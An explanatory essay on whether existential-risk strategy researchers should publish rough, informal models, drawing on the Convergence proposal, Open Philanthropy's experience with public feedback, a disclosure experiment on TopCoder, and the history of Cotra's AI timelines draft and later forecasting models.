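# Publishing informal research models in existential-risk fields

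## What are informal research models, and who proposed publishing them?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. Common examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. People who study these risks spend much of their time on questions of priority, such as which risk deserves funding, whether to approach governments now or later, and whether to speed up or slow down a new technology. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson call this strategy research, which they define as high-level research on how best to achieve a high-level goal, such as reducing existential risk. "Macrostrategy", a term used mostly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, means nearly the same thing.

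Researchers answer such questions with models, which are simplified accounts of how some part of the world works and need not contain equations. *Why Model?* (Epstein, 2008) points out that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is already running a model. Usually that model is implicit, meaning nobody has written it down. Its assumptions are hidden, and nobody has checked whether they are consistent, what follows from them or how they fit the data. An informal research model, or rough model for short, is one that a researcher has written down in words, a diagram or a few numbers, without bringing it up to academic standards.

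### A worked example

Take a foundation with $10 million to spend on two risks. Its director has a feeling that the money should go to the bigger one. That feeling is an implicit model. On paper, with invented numbers, it might begin like this. Risk A has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe this century and risk B a 2% chance, and the two catastrophes would be equally bad. Each million spent on A removes 1% of whatever risk from A remains. B is more tractable, and each million removes 10% of what remains. The value of the next million is then:

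reduction in risk = remaining probability × share removed per million

The first million spent on A lowers the risk by 10% × 1%, or 0.1 percentage points. The first million spent on B lowers it by 2% × 10%, or 0.2 points, so the smaller risk should get the first million. Returns on B shrink with each million spent, and the eighth would lower the risk slightly less than the first million on A. The best split is $7 million for B and $3 million for A. If the two probabilities add, that split lowers the total risk by about 1.34 percentage points, compared with 0.96 if everything goes to A, which was the director's first instinct.

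Writing the model down also makes its weaknesses visible. Halving the guess about B, so that each million removes 5% of the remaining risk instead of 10%, changes the best split to $8 million for A and $2 million for B. Epstein lists this kind of test, sensitivity analysis, among the main advantages of explicit models, and he doubts that anyone can do it with a model in the head. Here the result suggests that the director should find out more about tractability, which the original hunch left out. Readers can also see what the written model omits. Rozendal and colleagues, who give the division of resources between risks as a typical problem of strategy research, think it should depend on timelines as well as risk levels, but the director wrote nothing about when either catastrophe might come.

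Some objections defeat a plan no matter how its percentages are adjusted. A colleague might point out, for example, that the programme against B trains people in techniques that could cause B, so each million spent raises the risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a fact or argument of this kind a crucial consideration, meaning one that would greatly change which actions seem worth taking. He introduced the concept in 2007, according to the entry *Crucial consideration* on the EA Forum. The forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In a later talk, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014), Bostrom gave the example of a hiker who is working out how much water to pour away to lighten the load, then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose.

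The director could have found out most of this alone by spending an afternoon laying out the assumptions on paper and varying them. Only the remark about training needed a second person. The argument so far therefore supports writing a model down, but not publishing it.

### From private note to journal article

Several other forms lie between the director's sheet of paper and a journal, and they differ mainly in who checks the work and when. Only the author checks a private note. In limited circulation, the author shares a draft with chosen readers, usually as a private online document, and they comment in the margin. How critical they are depends on whom the author picked.

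On a forum, the author publishes first and the work is checked afterwards by whoever chooses to reply. That may be an expert, or nobody may reply at all. Many researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, post findings first on the forum LessWrong. The Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot, screens people more than papers. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, authors must first earn significant trust from existing members, and working in the field professionally is not enough.

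Colleagues usually read an institute's report before it is published, and invited outside readers may too. A company's review may have little to do with whether the work is true. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and blog posts, and that most comments from outside the research team concerned optics. A preprint is a paper in academic form that its authors post on a public server before peer review. It looks like a journal article, so readers who don't know the difference may mistake it for one.

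Journals and academic conferences check papers before publishing them. An editor or committee sends the paper to experts, who can demand changes or recommend rejection. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences need about three months. Reviewers also may not read the paper carefully. In computer science they work unpaid, and so many of them pass the job to ChatGPT that ICML, a major machine learning conference, has condemned the practice in its publication ethics.

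A text can go through several of these checks. Rozendal and colleagues got comments on their piece from several people, whom they thank by name, and then posted it on two forums. A critic commenting on one of the posts objected to their warning about "interacting" with the world before understanding it. One of the authors conceded that they should have written "affecting" or "changing", since taking part in a system and watching it from inside carries little risk. This corrected a real mistake, but the correction is in the comments, where a reader of the main text can miss it.

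### Why the field produces so many rough models

Informal models are rough partly because of the questions they address. Carrick Flynn, who recruited researchers for the Future of Humanity Institute, coined the term "disentanglement research" in 2017. The EA Forum's *Disentanglement research* describes it as work in areas where the core concepts, questions and methods are all under-defined. Bostrom's discussion of whether to fund nanotechnology is an example. Funding it could bring better medicine and clean energy, but also new weapons of mass destruction. If someone will develop it sooner or later anyway, responsible people had better get there first. If they are already ahead, extra money only leaves less time to prepare for the dangers. But perhaps nobody will prepare seriously until a large project is under way, in which case the project should start at once. Bostrom continues through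 several more reversals and sees no clear reason to think that he has reached the last one. An argument like this draws on engineering, military strategy, the psychology of institutions and forecasts about other technologies, so no single discipline has the referees to review it.

The world also offers little feedback. Bostrom observes that billions of people have tried to lead an ordinary good life and have learned a good deal about what works. Someone who wants to improve the next million years has no such record to consult. In the comments on the Convergence piece, one of its authors made a similar comparison with business: companies can adjust their strategies according to profit, while organisations working on existential risk have no signal so clear. Nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. A strategic model in this field can therefore stay wrong for decades without anyone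 noticing, and researchers have to rely on other people's criticism to find many of the errors that results would reveal in other fields.

In *The Short-Termism of 'Hard' Economics*, Noy and Noy (2022) write that economists sort nearly all their papers into formal theory, the measurement of causal effects, or structural modelling (a mathematical model of a particular system, filled in with estimates). They say that journal editors often judge empirical papers by how cleanly they isolate a cause rather than by how much the question matters. This favours research on narrow policies and large existing datasets over questions such as which paths economic growth might plausibly take over the rest of the century. Interviews and case studies can supplement an economics paper but never be its main content. Noy and Noy write only about economics and concede that there are exceptions to each of their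 claims. They think many of the profession's norms have good reasons behind them but are applied too rigidly.

Holden Karnofsky, then head of the large funder Open Philanthropy, made a wider version of the complaint to the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours (2018). He thought universities are built to push the frontier of knowledge and have almost no place for the work of pulling existing knowledge together to decide what to do. His example was David Roodman's review of the research on prison and crime. Roodman tried to replicate the best studies, found fatal flaws in about half of them, and reached a different conclusion from the one their abstracts suggest. Several journals rejected the review, which Karnofsky attributed to its lack of a new method or insight. He had commissioned the work and admired it, so he was not a neutral judge of why it was rejected.

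By Karnofsky's account, however, Roodman's review was more thorough than the literature it examined, which makes it very different from a rough model. Work can miss the academic standard because its author has not checked it, or because no journal wants that kind of work, however well checked. The first kind warrants suspicion, but the second may deserve as much trust as a published article. A label such as "not peer-reviewed" does not distinguish the two.

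### The Convergence proposal

Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson made their proposal in 2019 on behalf of Convergence, then a new organisation for strategy research on existential risk. The advice about publishing takes up two short paragraphs near the end of a long piece. Most of the piece argues that the field needs more strategy research, and the advice depends on that argument.

They sort research by its distance from action. Values research covers what to care about, strategy research covers how best to achieve the resulting goal, and tactics research covers how to carry out the plan, for instance how to foster trust between the American and Chinese governments over AI. People who skip strategy research still act on an implicit strategy, such as the unexamined rule that when something seems important, one should persuade influential people of it. Following that rule can backfire,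 because a clumsy approach to the wrong policymakers could make governments less willing to take existential risk seriously. The authors argue that implicit models in a young field are often wrong because they have been given little thought and haven't been exposed to feedback.

They think strategy research is most valuable once a community has settled on its goal but doesn't yet know how to reach it. They expect progress to be slow at first, while the questions are still hard to separate, then to speed up as each answer opens up new questions, and to slow again when only the hard ones remain. They place existential-risk research early in this process. As evidence that there is something to find, they mention two earlier discoveries that redirected the field, namely that AI might be an existential risk and that synthetic biology might be one.

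The authors encourage researchers to share their strategic insights in write-ups and blog posts. They believe that most researchers have implicit models that would fall short of academic publication standards if written down, but they want researchers to share them anyway. Others in the field could then build on the models and improve them, and donors and aspiring researchers could more easily understand the crucial considerations. The authors make an exception for information hazards, which are risks of harm from spreading true information. They also say that research organisations should reward staff for writing up ideas publicly, even when the ideas are provisional, and suggest that newcomers test their aptitude by writing and sharing a simple model of their own.

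Much of this is assertion. The authors introduce their claim about most researchers with "we believe" and cite no survey to support it. The claim is plausible enough, since Epstein would say the same of everybody, but the proposal also depends on a good share of these models being worth reading, which the authors do not try to show. One commenter doubted it. He thought that many crucial considerations remained undiscovered, but that this style of research had already found nearly all those it could reliably find, and he invited Convergence to prove him wrong within a few years.

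The authors also give no example of someone publishing a rough model that others then improved. AI and synthetic biology show that a single idea can redirect a field, but not that early, informal publication produced the idea or made it better. Private discussion among colleagues might have worked as well. The authors don't mention that turning a hunch into something a donor can follow takes a lot of work. They also assume that outsiders will give a provisional model only the weight it deserves. Yet they list among the possible harms that bad research makes good research harder to find, and they propose no minimum standard for what researchers should post.

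They argue that strategy research is less likely to cause harm directly because its recommendations are general and far from implementation, which leaves time to catch mistakes. This is in tension with the benefits they promise, since a model that leads a donor to move money is close to implementation. They admit that they discuss the possible harms only briefly, and they ask for further research. They describe some kinds of dangerous information that fall under the exception, but give no procedure for recognising it in a particular draft. They also don't say who should decide when researchers disagree about whether a model is safe to post.

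## Does publishing unfinished work lead to better research?

Rozendal and colleagues want researchers to publish rough models so that others can build on them and improve them. This could happen through correction, where readers find a mistake and tell the author, who revises the model. Correction requires readers who know something the author doesn't, and an author who listens to them. It could also happen through reuse, where readers use the model in their own work. The author may not hear about it, so the model has to be one that a stranger can separate into its parts without help.

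### What one funder heard back from its readers

Karnofsky originally believed in publishing reasoning so that outsiders could correct it. In 2007, the year he co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, he attacked large foundations for keeping their reasoning confidential and wrote that even Bill Gates would benefit from more outside perspectives. He later recalled assuming that useful knowledge is scattered widely and that nobody can predict who will have it, so he thought an organisation should publish its views in as much detail and to as many people as possible, and invite comment. Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving, adopted the practice.

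By September 2016, Karnofsky had changed his mind about how much to publish. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (2016), he announced that Open Philanthropy had stopped writing in detail about every grant. Its reasons for a grant increasingly came from long conversations with experts and from its own specialists' knowledge, and he saw no practical way to write all of that down. Two posts on the risks of advanced AI had taken him more than 70 hours and still gave only an outline. Readers who saw an outline offered few helpful criticisms, so Open Philanthropy relied on the people who knew each subject best to provide them.

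In 2017 he put the point more strongly. After nearly a decade of detailed public writing, he struggled to think of a case in which a public comment from an unexpected source had raised a new and important consideration that changed a view. Open Philanthropy had changed its views and received plenty of valuable criticism, but that criticism came from a small number of well-informed people who followed the work closely and usually had some other relationship with the organisation. Other readers sent points that were reasonable but familiar, seemed unreasonable, or made no sense to him. He also feared that careless public writing would damage relations with the best critics, and so reduce the amount of correction Open Philanthropy received.

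Karnofsky allowed that many of the outsiders may have been right and that Open Philanthropy had failed to learn from people with different assumptions, much as academics are seldom moved by critics from outside their field. He also conceded some truth in a less flattering explanation, that he had valued public discussion when he was an outsider who lacked information and valued it less once he could get that information privately.

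He still saw reasons to publish. Writing for the public made him clarify his thinking, and he learned from the reactions which parts were most controversial. Well-informed critics gave better feedback when they had a text to respond to. Some of these critics had started out as ordinary readers who liked the reasoning, got in touch, learned more, and later changed his mind. He wondered where the next generation of such critics would come from if all the serious conversations took place offline. If he is right, counting useful comments from strangers understates how much publication helps correct errors, because the count leaves out later criticism from readers he has since come to know.

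Many corrections also came before publication. Open Philanthropy explained in 2014 that it showed draft write-ups to the charities they described, and that the charities often corrected it on key points. It said much of the time spent on a public page was better classified as "refining and checking our thinking" than as making the thinking public. By 2017 Karnofsky had a firm rule of showing a draft to anyone whose views he discussed, and he almost always learned something that improved it. A charity has good reason to read a draft closely when its donors will see the final version, and it might never have seen an internal memo. Planning to publish therefore led to corrections of a kind that rarely came after publication.

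Several readers answered Karnofsky in the comments in 2017. One pointed out that academics publish to spread knowledge as well as to get feedback, and argued that as an organisation becomes more expert, it gains less from publishing while its readers gain more. Another said that Open Philanthropy's work had saved them months of repeating research, often with worse results. A third always began with its short reviews when looking into a new area, and a fourth had found its reports on biological risk very valuable. These comments come from a few people who liked the work, and nobody checked the claim about months saved. But they describe readers using the work in their own research, a benefit that a funder can easily overlook when it asks what it has learned from its readers.

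### How far does this generalise?

The account is one man's recollection, and he doesn't say how many comments he received or how many views changed. He may also remember his advisers as more helpful than they were. If a stranger raises a point in a comment and a trusted expert repeats it a month later, he is likely to credit the expert.

Open Philanthropy also gave its readers less to correct than a rough model would. Karnofsky said that it could publish only part of the case for its decisions, and that this was one cause of the poor response. Readers can't find a faulty assumption in an unrecorded conversation with an expert. A model like the $10 million example lists every guess, which makes it much easier for a stranger to point out that the guess about tractability is too high.

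A junior researcher has no specialist staff and few experts to consult, so public comments may be the best feedback available. Karnofsky's history suggests this, since he found outside comments less useful as his private network grew. But well-informed people had a strong reason to read what a large funder wrote and perhaps apply for its money. An unknown author can't count on such readers and may get no comments.

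One part of his experience probably carries over. Few people know any given strategic question well, and in a small field the author can often reach most of them by email. If the author only wants corrections, sending a draft to five well-chosen readers may work nearly as well as posting it publicly. The case for posting publicly depends on the chance of reaching an unexpected critic, on recruiting new critics, and above all on others reusing the work.

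### An experiment on early disclosure

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, tested what happens when people can reuse each other's unfinished work. They call sharing work in progress intermediate disclosure, and sharing it only once it is complete final disclosure. Patents and journals use final disclosure. Open-source programmers practise intermediate disclosure, as did the laboratories of the public Human Genome Project, which released new sequence data within 24 hours. These institutions differ in so many other ways that comparing them would reveal little about disclosure itself, so Boudreau and Lakhani set up a contest in which they could vary only the disclosure rule.

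They recruited 733 people from 69 countries through TopCoder, a platform on which programmers compete to solve problems. A little under half were professionals and the rest were students. The problem came from Harvard Medical School. Participants had two weeks to write a program that works out which gene segments each of 100,000 genetic sequences came from, as accurately and as quickly as possible. An automatic test gave every submission a score that combined accuracy and speed, and participants could only learn whether a change had helped by submitting the program.

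Boudreau and Lakhani ranked the participants by their record on the platform, divided them into sets of three with similar skill, and randomly assigned one member of each set to each of three groups. In the closed group (final disclosure), participants could see everyone's scores and rankings but not each other's code until the end. In the open group (intermediate disclosure), members could read every submission as soon as it was made, including its full code, score and author. The mixed group followed the closed rule for the first week and the open rule for the second, when its members could also read everything submitted in the first.

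Each group had $1,000 in prizes a week. In the closed group, the five best programs won $500, $250, $125, $75 and $50. In the open group, the five best won half those amounts, and the other half went to the people whose earlier code the winners had used. Participants reported whose code they had used and how much of their solution came from it. These reports didn't affect their own prizes, so they lost no money by being honest.

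The results, with scores rescaled so that the best program gets 100, were as follows.

| | Closed group | Mixed group | Open group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 245 | 244 | 244 |
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Final score at the 90th percentile | 47 | 61 | 94 |
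| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Openness reduced effort. In the closed group, 19% of members submitted something, compared with 14% in the open group. Those who took part made about seven submissions each in the closed group and three in the open group. (Boudreau and Lakhani print the second average as 3.9, but 99 submissions from 33 people is an average of 3.0, which also fits the 56% drop they report in their text.) Participants in the open group reported working 10.0 hours on average, compared with 14.1 in the closed group, though only 60% answered that survey.

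People in the open group reused each other's work heavily. Of the 33 who submitted something, 30 read other people's code, and they opened about 34 solutions each. Dozens more read code without submitting any. Some may have been curious, and others may have given up after seeing the competition.

The best work in the open group was much better than the best in the closed group, although the open group had fewer people and they worked fewer hours. But the open group's median score was slightly lower, so the typical participant gained nothing. Most participants' scores in the open group rose smoothly together, close behind the leader's. In the closed group, scores moved up and down with no common pattern, as one would expect of people learning alone.

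Openness also narrowed the search. Three experts classified every submission by which of ten basic techniques it used, and counted each combination as a separate approach. The open group tried 19 approaches in 99 submissions, 30% fewer than the closed group's 27 in 319. This may be partly because the open group made fewer submissions, which Boudreau and Lakhani admit they can't entirely rule out, and it tried more approaches per submission. But people in the open group apparently also saw what was working and moved to it. The better evidence for this convergence is that each person tried fewer approaches, the submissions clustered more heavily on a few of them, and every submission used an approach with above-average potential, judged by the best score anyone achieved with it.

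There was only one group of each kind, so an unusually good idea early in the open group could have produced much of the difference. The mixed group's results make this somewhat less likely, because they fell between those of the other two groups on participation, submissions, approaches and best score. But Boudreau and Lakhani warn that the higher quality under openness "is not a generalizable finding". They claim only that the trade-offs generalize, with early disclosure increasing reuse but reducing effort and independent exploration.

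### Why exploration matters more without a score

Independent exploration is valuable when nobody yet knows which kind of solution is best. Boudreau and Lakhani give the example of aircraft landing gear. Designers pursued at least four approaches in parallel before retractable gear prevailed. If they had all refined the first workable design, they might have ended up with excellent fixed landing gear instead.

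Suppose ten researchers each choose an approach to a problem, and each has a one-in-five chance of choosing one that can solve it. If they choose independently, the chance that at least one picks an approach that can work is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If all ten adopt the approach of whoever publishes first, the chance is only 20%, no matter how well they refine it.

TopCoder's participants could escape this trap because they could see from the scores which approach was ahead, and anyone who copied a bad algorithm found out at the next submission. Strategy research has no automatic test, and Rozendal and colleagues' comparison with business suggests that real-world results may not give clear feedback either. Researchers who read an early model may converge on it because it came first, its author is well known or it is easy to work with, reasons that have little to do with whether it is right.

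Exploration is also less valuable without a score. The 89% in the example is useful only if someone can later recognise which of the ten was on the right track. A donor who has ten incompatible models of when to approach governments about AI, and no way to choose among them, may be no better off than a donor who has one. Researchers in such a field need criticism to do some of the sorting that the score did for the programmers, so they must see each other's work at some point.

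The result on effort applies less clearly to informal research models. Programmers who had to share both their code and their prize money worked less. A researcher who posts a model usually has no prize to lose, though an academic may lose the chance to publish first. Boudreau and Lakhani note that open-source projects often make up for weak financial rewards with other motives, such as wanting to learn or help, and with contributions small enough to take little effort. Forum posts are more like those contributions than like contest entries.

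Boudreau and Lakhani suggest early disclosure for problems where people already know the best general approach, and final disclosure where variety is worth more. Rozendal and colleagues describe existential-risk research as being at an early stage, in which even the questions are hard to separate. The experiment gives the least support to immediate openness for problems of this kind. The mixed rule may suit the field better. Researchers would first write down their own models separately and then publish them all. In the experiment, the mixed rule produced nearly as many approaches as the closed rule, a higher top score, and the best median of the three, though with a single group that median could easily be luck.

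Evidence from genetics shows how much reuse can depend on access. While the public Human Genome Project was releasing its data, the private firm Celera was racing to sequence the same genome and protected what it found. Genes that Celera sequenced first stayed under its intellectual property for up to two years, until the public project resequenced them and put them in the public domain. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, used this temporary protection to study its effects and found that Celera's rights reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30%.

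This is a large effect for a restriction that lasted two years at most, and it was found in real research rather than a contest. It does not show that the additional research was better. A gene sequence is also closer to a finished product than to a rough model, and others can build on it without first checking whether its author's judgement was sound. Freely releasing a questionable model might increase later work by just as much but send it in the wrong direction.

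### A chain of timeline models

Rozendal and colleagues gave no example of a rough model that others took up, but a well-documented one appeared the following year. In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, posted a draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) said that she had concentrated on the framework's structure, that the numbers were "very much in flux" and that the report might well contain errors. She wanted feedback, and shared the full text and a working model in Python.

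She also asked them not to share it widely in a "low-bandwidth way", for example by posting the key graphs on Facebook or Twitter. The conclusions were not yet Open Philanthropy's official view. She wanted to give the whole model to people who would work through it, without the headline number being shared on its own. In December someone else reposted *Draft report on AI timelines* on the EA Forum with her permission, and warned that Cotra might not read the comments there. In an interview with her the following May, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), the host still called the report a draft, so anyone waiting for a finished version would have waited at least eight months.

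The model compares the amount of computation needed to train a transformative system with the amount that somebody can afford. The second quantity grows as chips get cheaper and investors spend more. The first falls as researchers find more efficient methods:

computation needed in a given year = computation needed with 2020 methods ÷ improvement in methods since 2020

Transformative AI becomes possible once the affordable amount of computation exceeds the amount needed. Cotra gave weight to six hypotheses about the amount needed with 2020 methods. Several use biology as a yardstick, which is why the model was nicknamed "Bio Anchors". The lowest estimate, about 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, starts from the computation a human brain performs while a child grows up. The highest, about 10⁴¹, starts from the computation performed by all animal brains over the course of evolution. Because this range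 is so wide, a great deal depends on Cotra's judgement.

The rate of improvement also matters a lot. Cotra's main source was a study of image-recognition programs, in which the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three and a half years, depending on the hypothesis. Over twelve years, halving every 16 months reduces the requirement by a factor of 512, compared with 64 for halving every two years and 16 for every three years. The blogger Scott Alexander later singled out this parameter as the one that went badly wrong, but added in her defence that the study was the only one of its kind when she did the work.

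People offered corrections to Cotra's report both before and after its release. David Roodman, who also reviewed the prison research discussed earlier, commented on a version in April 2020, five months before any version was public. His main criticism concerned the draft's "ecumenical" approach, according to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*. This review did not appear on the EA Forum until September 2022, so readers could not see it for almost two years after the draft's release.

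After the release, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in a comment that the computation needed was probably much lower than Cotra thought. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method in an essay of December 2021. In August 2022 Cotra moved her median, the year by which she gave even odds of transformative AI, from about 2050 to about 2040. She attributed the change mostly to further thought and talking with people, and less to events in the world. Public criticism may have contributed, but the change could also have come from private conversations with colleagues. Yudkowsky believes that his essay had roughly no effect on Open Philanthropy, although Karnofsky published a reply to it within the month.

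The draft did eventually attract the kind of reader Karnofsky could hardly remember meeting. When Alexander looked back at the model in an essay years later, a commenter named David Schneider-Joseph raised a point about one of Cotra's estimates. Alexander, who had followed the debate closely for years, shared it in *Open Thread 422* as something he "hadn't heard before". So an unexpected critic can add something new, but this one came far too late to improve the draft, and after a popular blog had brought the subject to a large audience.

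Reuse is easier to trace, since well over a hundred later posts and comments link to *Draft report on AI timelines*. A link may be only a passing mention, but some posts discussed individual parts of the model, such as its comparisons with a human lifetime and with evolution, and another discussed how a new result from Google DeepMind should change the forecast. Kokotajlo, who did not work at Open Philanthropy, recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing each parameter to a value he found more plausible, and ending with a median of around 2030. He could do this because Cotra had released a spreadsheet he could recalculate, and a polished article with fixed graphs would have been less useful to him.

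Yudkowsky thought this counted against the model. He argued that if the same framework gives 2030 or 2050 depending on who fills it in, people are starting with an intuition and choosing parameters to match. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe. Even if Yudkowsky was right, the spreadsheet showed exactly where Kokotajlo and Cotra disagreed, which two dates alone would not have done, though it did not show whose estimate was correct.

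Kokotajlo's enthusiasm also shows the danger of convergence. He wrote that "all discussion of AI timelines should begin there" and that everyone should base their forecasts on variations of Cotra's model instead of averaging it with other methods. If the field had followed his advice, an error in the framework would have spread to every forecast. The field did not converge that completely. Two months after the draft's release, Kokotajlo posted an estimate derived from long-run economic growth, and in March 2021 Open Philanthropy released one based on the record of other ambitious research goals.

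In January 2023, Tom Davidson published a model that extended Cotra's rough one. He kept Cotra's central idea that a certain amount of computation, adjusted for better methods, would be enough to train a system of a given ability. But he asked how quickly AI would go from performing a modest share of human cognitive work to performing all of it, a process usually known as take-off. Cotra had treated the improvement in methods as a steady trend. In Davidson's model, AI takes over part of the research on chips and methods, so progress speeds up as the systems improve. His work is weak evidence for the value of publication, though, because he also worked at Open Philanthropy and could have read Cotra's draft even if it had never been shared outside the organization.

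Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation best known for the scenario AI 2027 (2025). Critics soon attacked the models behind it. The group estimated how much computation would be available much as Cotra had, by working out who makes the chips and who will pay for them. It dropped her comparisons with brains and evolution, and based its timelines largely on the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Its models also include the feedback loop central to Davidson's, in which AI speeds up AI research.

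People who know this work disagree about whether it descends from Cotra's. Kokotajlo has confirmed that he thinks it does. Another participant in the same discussion found the claim strange, since the later models are "obviously not building on Cotra's thing". The equations support the sceptic, at least for the timelines. Kokotajlo seems to have taken from Cotra the practice of forecasting AI with an explicit model whose every input others can see and dispute, but that kind of influence is hard to verify.

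Early release probably mattered most for Kokotajlo's own reworking of the spreadsheet. It was unnecessary for Davidson's model and influenced the AI Futures Project at most indirectly. Whether this chain of work is better research depends on the standard. One defender of Cotra's draft argued that a model can move a conversation forward even if it turns out to be wrong and its method wasn't easy to defend at the time. Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't see how anyone would build something sound on such a foundation.

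## Who is left out when models circulate only in private?

Cotra's draft was public, but many others in the field circulate only as shared Google Docs, and some are never published. In 2019 Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, asked on LessWrong why so much discussion happens there. Authors had invited him to comment on their drafts, and he noticed that these often drew about ten times as many comments as a typical Alignment Forum post. Some comments only corrected typos, but many were substantial, and some came from people who almost never wrote in public.

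Dai thought this was wasteful. If the author disagrees with a comment or has no room for it, he or she leaves it out of the final text, and later readers never learn of the objection. Dai wanted to know why people were so willing to comment in these documents, and whether they would do the same on a public draft.

His figure is an impression, and he was comparing unlike things, since an author who asks twenty people for help will usually get more feedback than one who posts an essay and waits. But the people who answered him mostly tried to explain the difference and didn't dispute it.

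### Why authors and critics prefer a private draft

One researcher who circulated drafts privately, and thought others should too, gave three reasons why this helps authors. First, an author usually knows who can improve a piece, and opening it to everyone lowers the average quality of the feedback. Second, sending someone a draft implies a promise to take their criticism seriously, whereas nobody expects an author to answer every comment under a public post. Critics therefore have more reason to make an effort, and the exchange may strengthen a working relationship. Third, the author can make an embarrassing mistake in front of a few people instead of leaving it on the public record.

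He also thought the arrangement was good for the field. A small group refines early work while little is at stake, and publication is for work the author will vouch for. On this view, publication gives strangers some assurance that a text is worth their time, which they would lose if everybody posted first drafts. He still wanted open and even adversarial argument after publication, because the chosen readers might all share a blind spot.

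Other participants explained why critics like private drafts. In a Google Doc, critics can comment beside the sentence they are discussing and propose new wording that the author can accept with a click, so the author revises the draft during the discussion. With a blog post, the author has to collect the comments, find time to write a revision and hope the critics come back to read it.

Casual remarks also take less effort in private. One participant said that polishing a comment for a public forum took three to five times as long, which often removed the motivation to write it. Among people who knew them, they could suggest that an AI system might take some complicated series of steps without anyone concluding that they were confident about it, but in public they felt obliged to add tedious qualifications. Someone who works for an organisation must also consider how a remark will reflect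 on it. A loosely worded comment can also attract critics who attack a side issue, and its author must then either spend an afternoon defending it or appear to be dodging the criticism.

A biologist reading the $10 million example might comment in the margin that the main laboratory working on risk B is about to lose staff, which she learned on a visit. She would probably never post that publicly. Many of the comments Dai saw would also not have been written on public drafts, so requiring all drafts to be public would lose some of those comments without letting anyone else read them.

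A member of LessWrong's team wanted to save at least the comments that people wouldn't mind sharing. He suggested a button, which Google Docs lacked, to publish the discussion with the finished text. This would only help if commenters agreed to it, and those who expected their remarks to become public might write more guardedly. Another participant proposed a thread where people could share drafts with the whole forum, an idea similar to the EA Forum's later Draft Amnesty events for unfinished posts.

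### Newcomers and uninvited readers

In *Why I Prefer Public Conversations* (2012), Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, describes what people lose when they are left out of private discussions, and he puts discoverability first. When asked how they had found Felicifia, a forum for utilitarians, more than half of respondents said through Google rather than through friends or links from other sites. A search engine would not have led them to a private document. Because only people who had found the forum answered, the responses don't show how many others would have joined a private discussion if invited. But they suggest that a community that relies on introductions will miss many interested people.

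Tomasik also valued being able to send someone a link to an old discussion without asking the participants for permission. He thought comments from strangers might be the most useful, because the author is least likely to have heard their ideas before. Karnofsky heard little new from strangers, which counts against this last point, but Tomasik's other points don't depend on whether the author learns anything.

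The researcher who defended private drafts agreed that they exclude people, and considered this a bigger problem than lost comments. Some people would make good early critics, or have early work that deserves good criticism, but can't get into the networks where drafts circulate. He answered that public forums let outsiders earn a place. If Alice sees Bob make good remarks under other people's posts, she is more likely to send him her next draft, or to agree when he asks her to read his.

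Another participant replied that insiders could watch for promising outsiders in this way but generally don't. Similarly, they could copy their best private comments into public threads, but they usually don't do that either. Neither participant gave numbers, but Dai's original observation somewhat supports the objection. If many of the most active commenters on private drafts hardly ever write in public, an outsider who posts excellent comments has few chances to talk with them. They may read the forum without posting, but an outsider can't know that.

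People who do get an invitation may still feel insecure. One participant worried that a single poor comment would end the invitations. They would then miss important arguments or whole articles, because many drafts are published much later or not at all. They had seen a couple of important unpublished drafts only because they heard about them by accident and asked for access. They also felt pressure to make a good first impression on people who never appeared on public forums. For someone in that position, commenting on a private draft is more stressful than commenting in a public thread, where taking part doesn't depend on an invitation.

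One of the people who had stressed how safe private documents feel said this had changed his view. He still thought they felt safer to authors and to commenters who knew the group well, but he was less sure about everyone else. He suggested letting people comment anonymously or privately to the author. Either option would make it easier for a newcomer to raise an objection that might turn out to be foolish, but neither would help people who had never heard of the draft.

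### Strategy research outside the institutes

Dai raised the same problem when he commented on Rozendal and colleagues' proposal that year. Someone had told him that people at places like the Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI did a "fair bit" of research and discussion on AI strategy in private. Judging by the acknowledgements, he thought the Convergence authors had little contact with those discussions, and said he was in a similar position. One of the authors agreed. They had therefore published their case for more strategy research without knowing how much already existed.

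An outsider may spend months on a question that a private group has already answered, or may assume that a well-known institute is working on a question that nobody has studied, and so leave it alone. A sceptical commenter in the same discussion asked what signs anyone would expect to see if private strategy research were succeeding. He saw few, and suspected that either people weren't doing the research or it wasn't producing results. People with access to private work might have had reason to disagree, but they could not have shown him why without sharing some of the research.

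Dai preferred to have a public discussion alongside the private one, provided there were enough people and money for both and information hazards were manageable. He thought that different ways of organising research produce different biases, so a field that uses several has fewer blind spots. Bitcoin and updateless decision theory, a theory of rational choice, came out of informal online discussions rather than universities, companies or government laboratories. These examples show that such discussions can produce important ideas, but they are little evidence of how often that happens, because they are two successes picked from a very large number of discussions.

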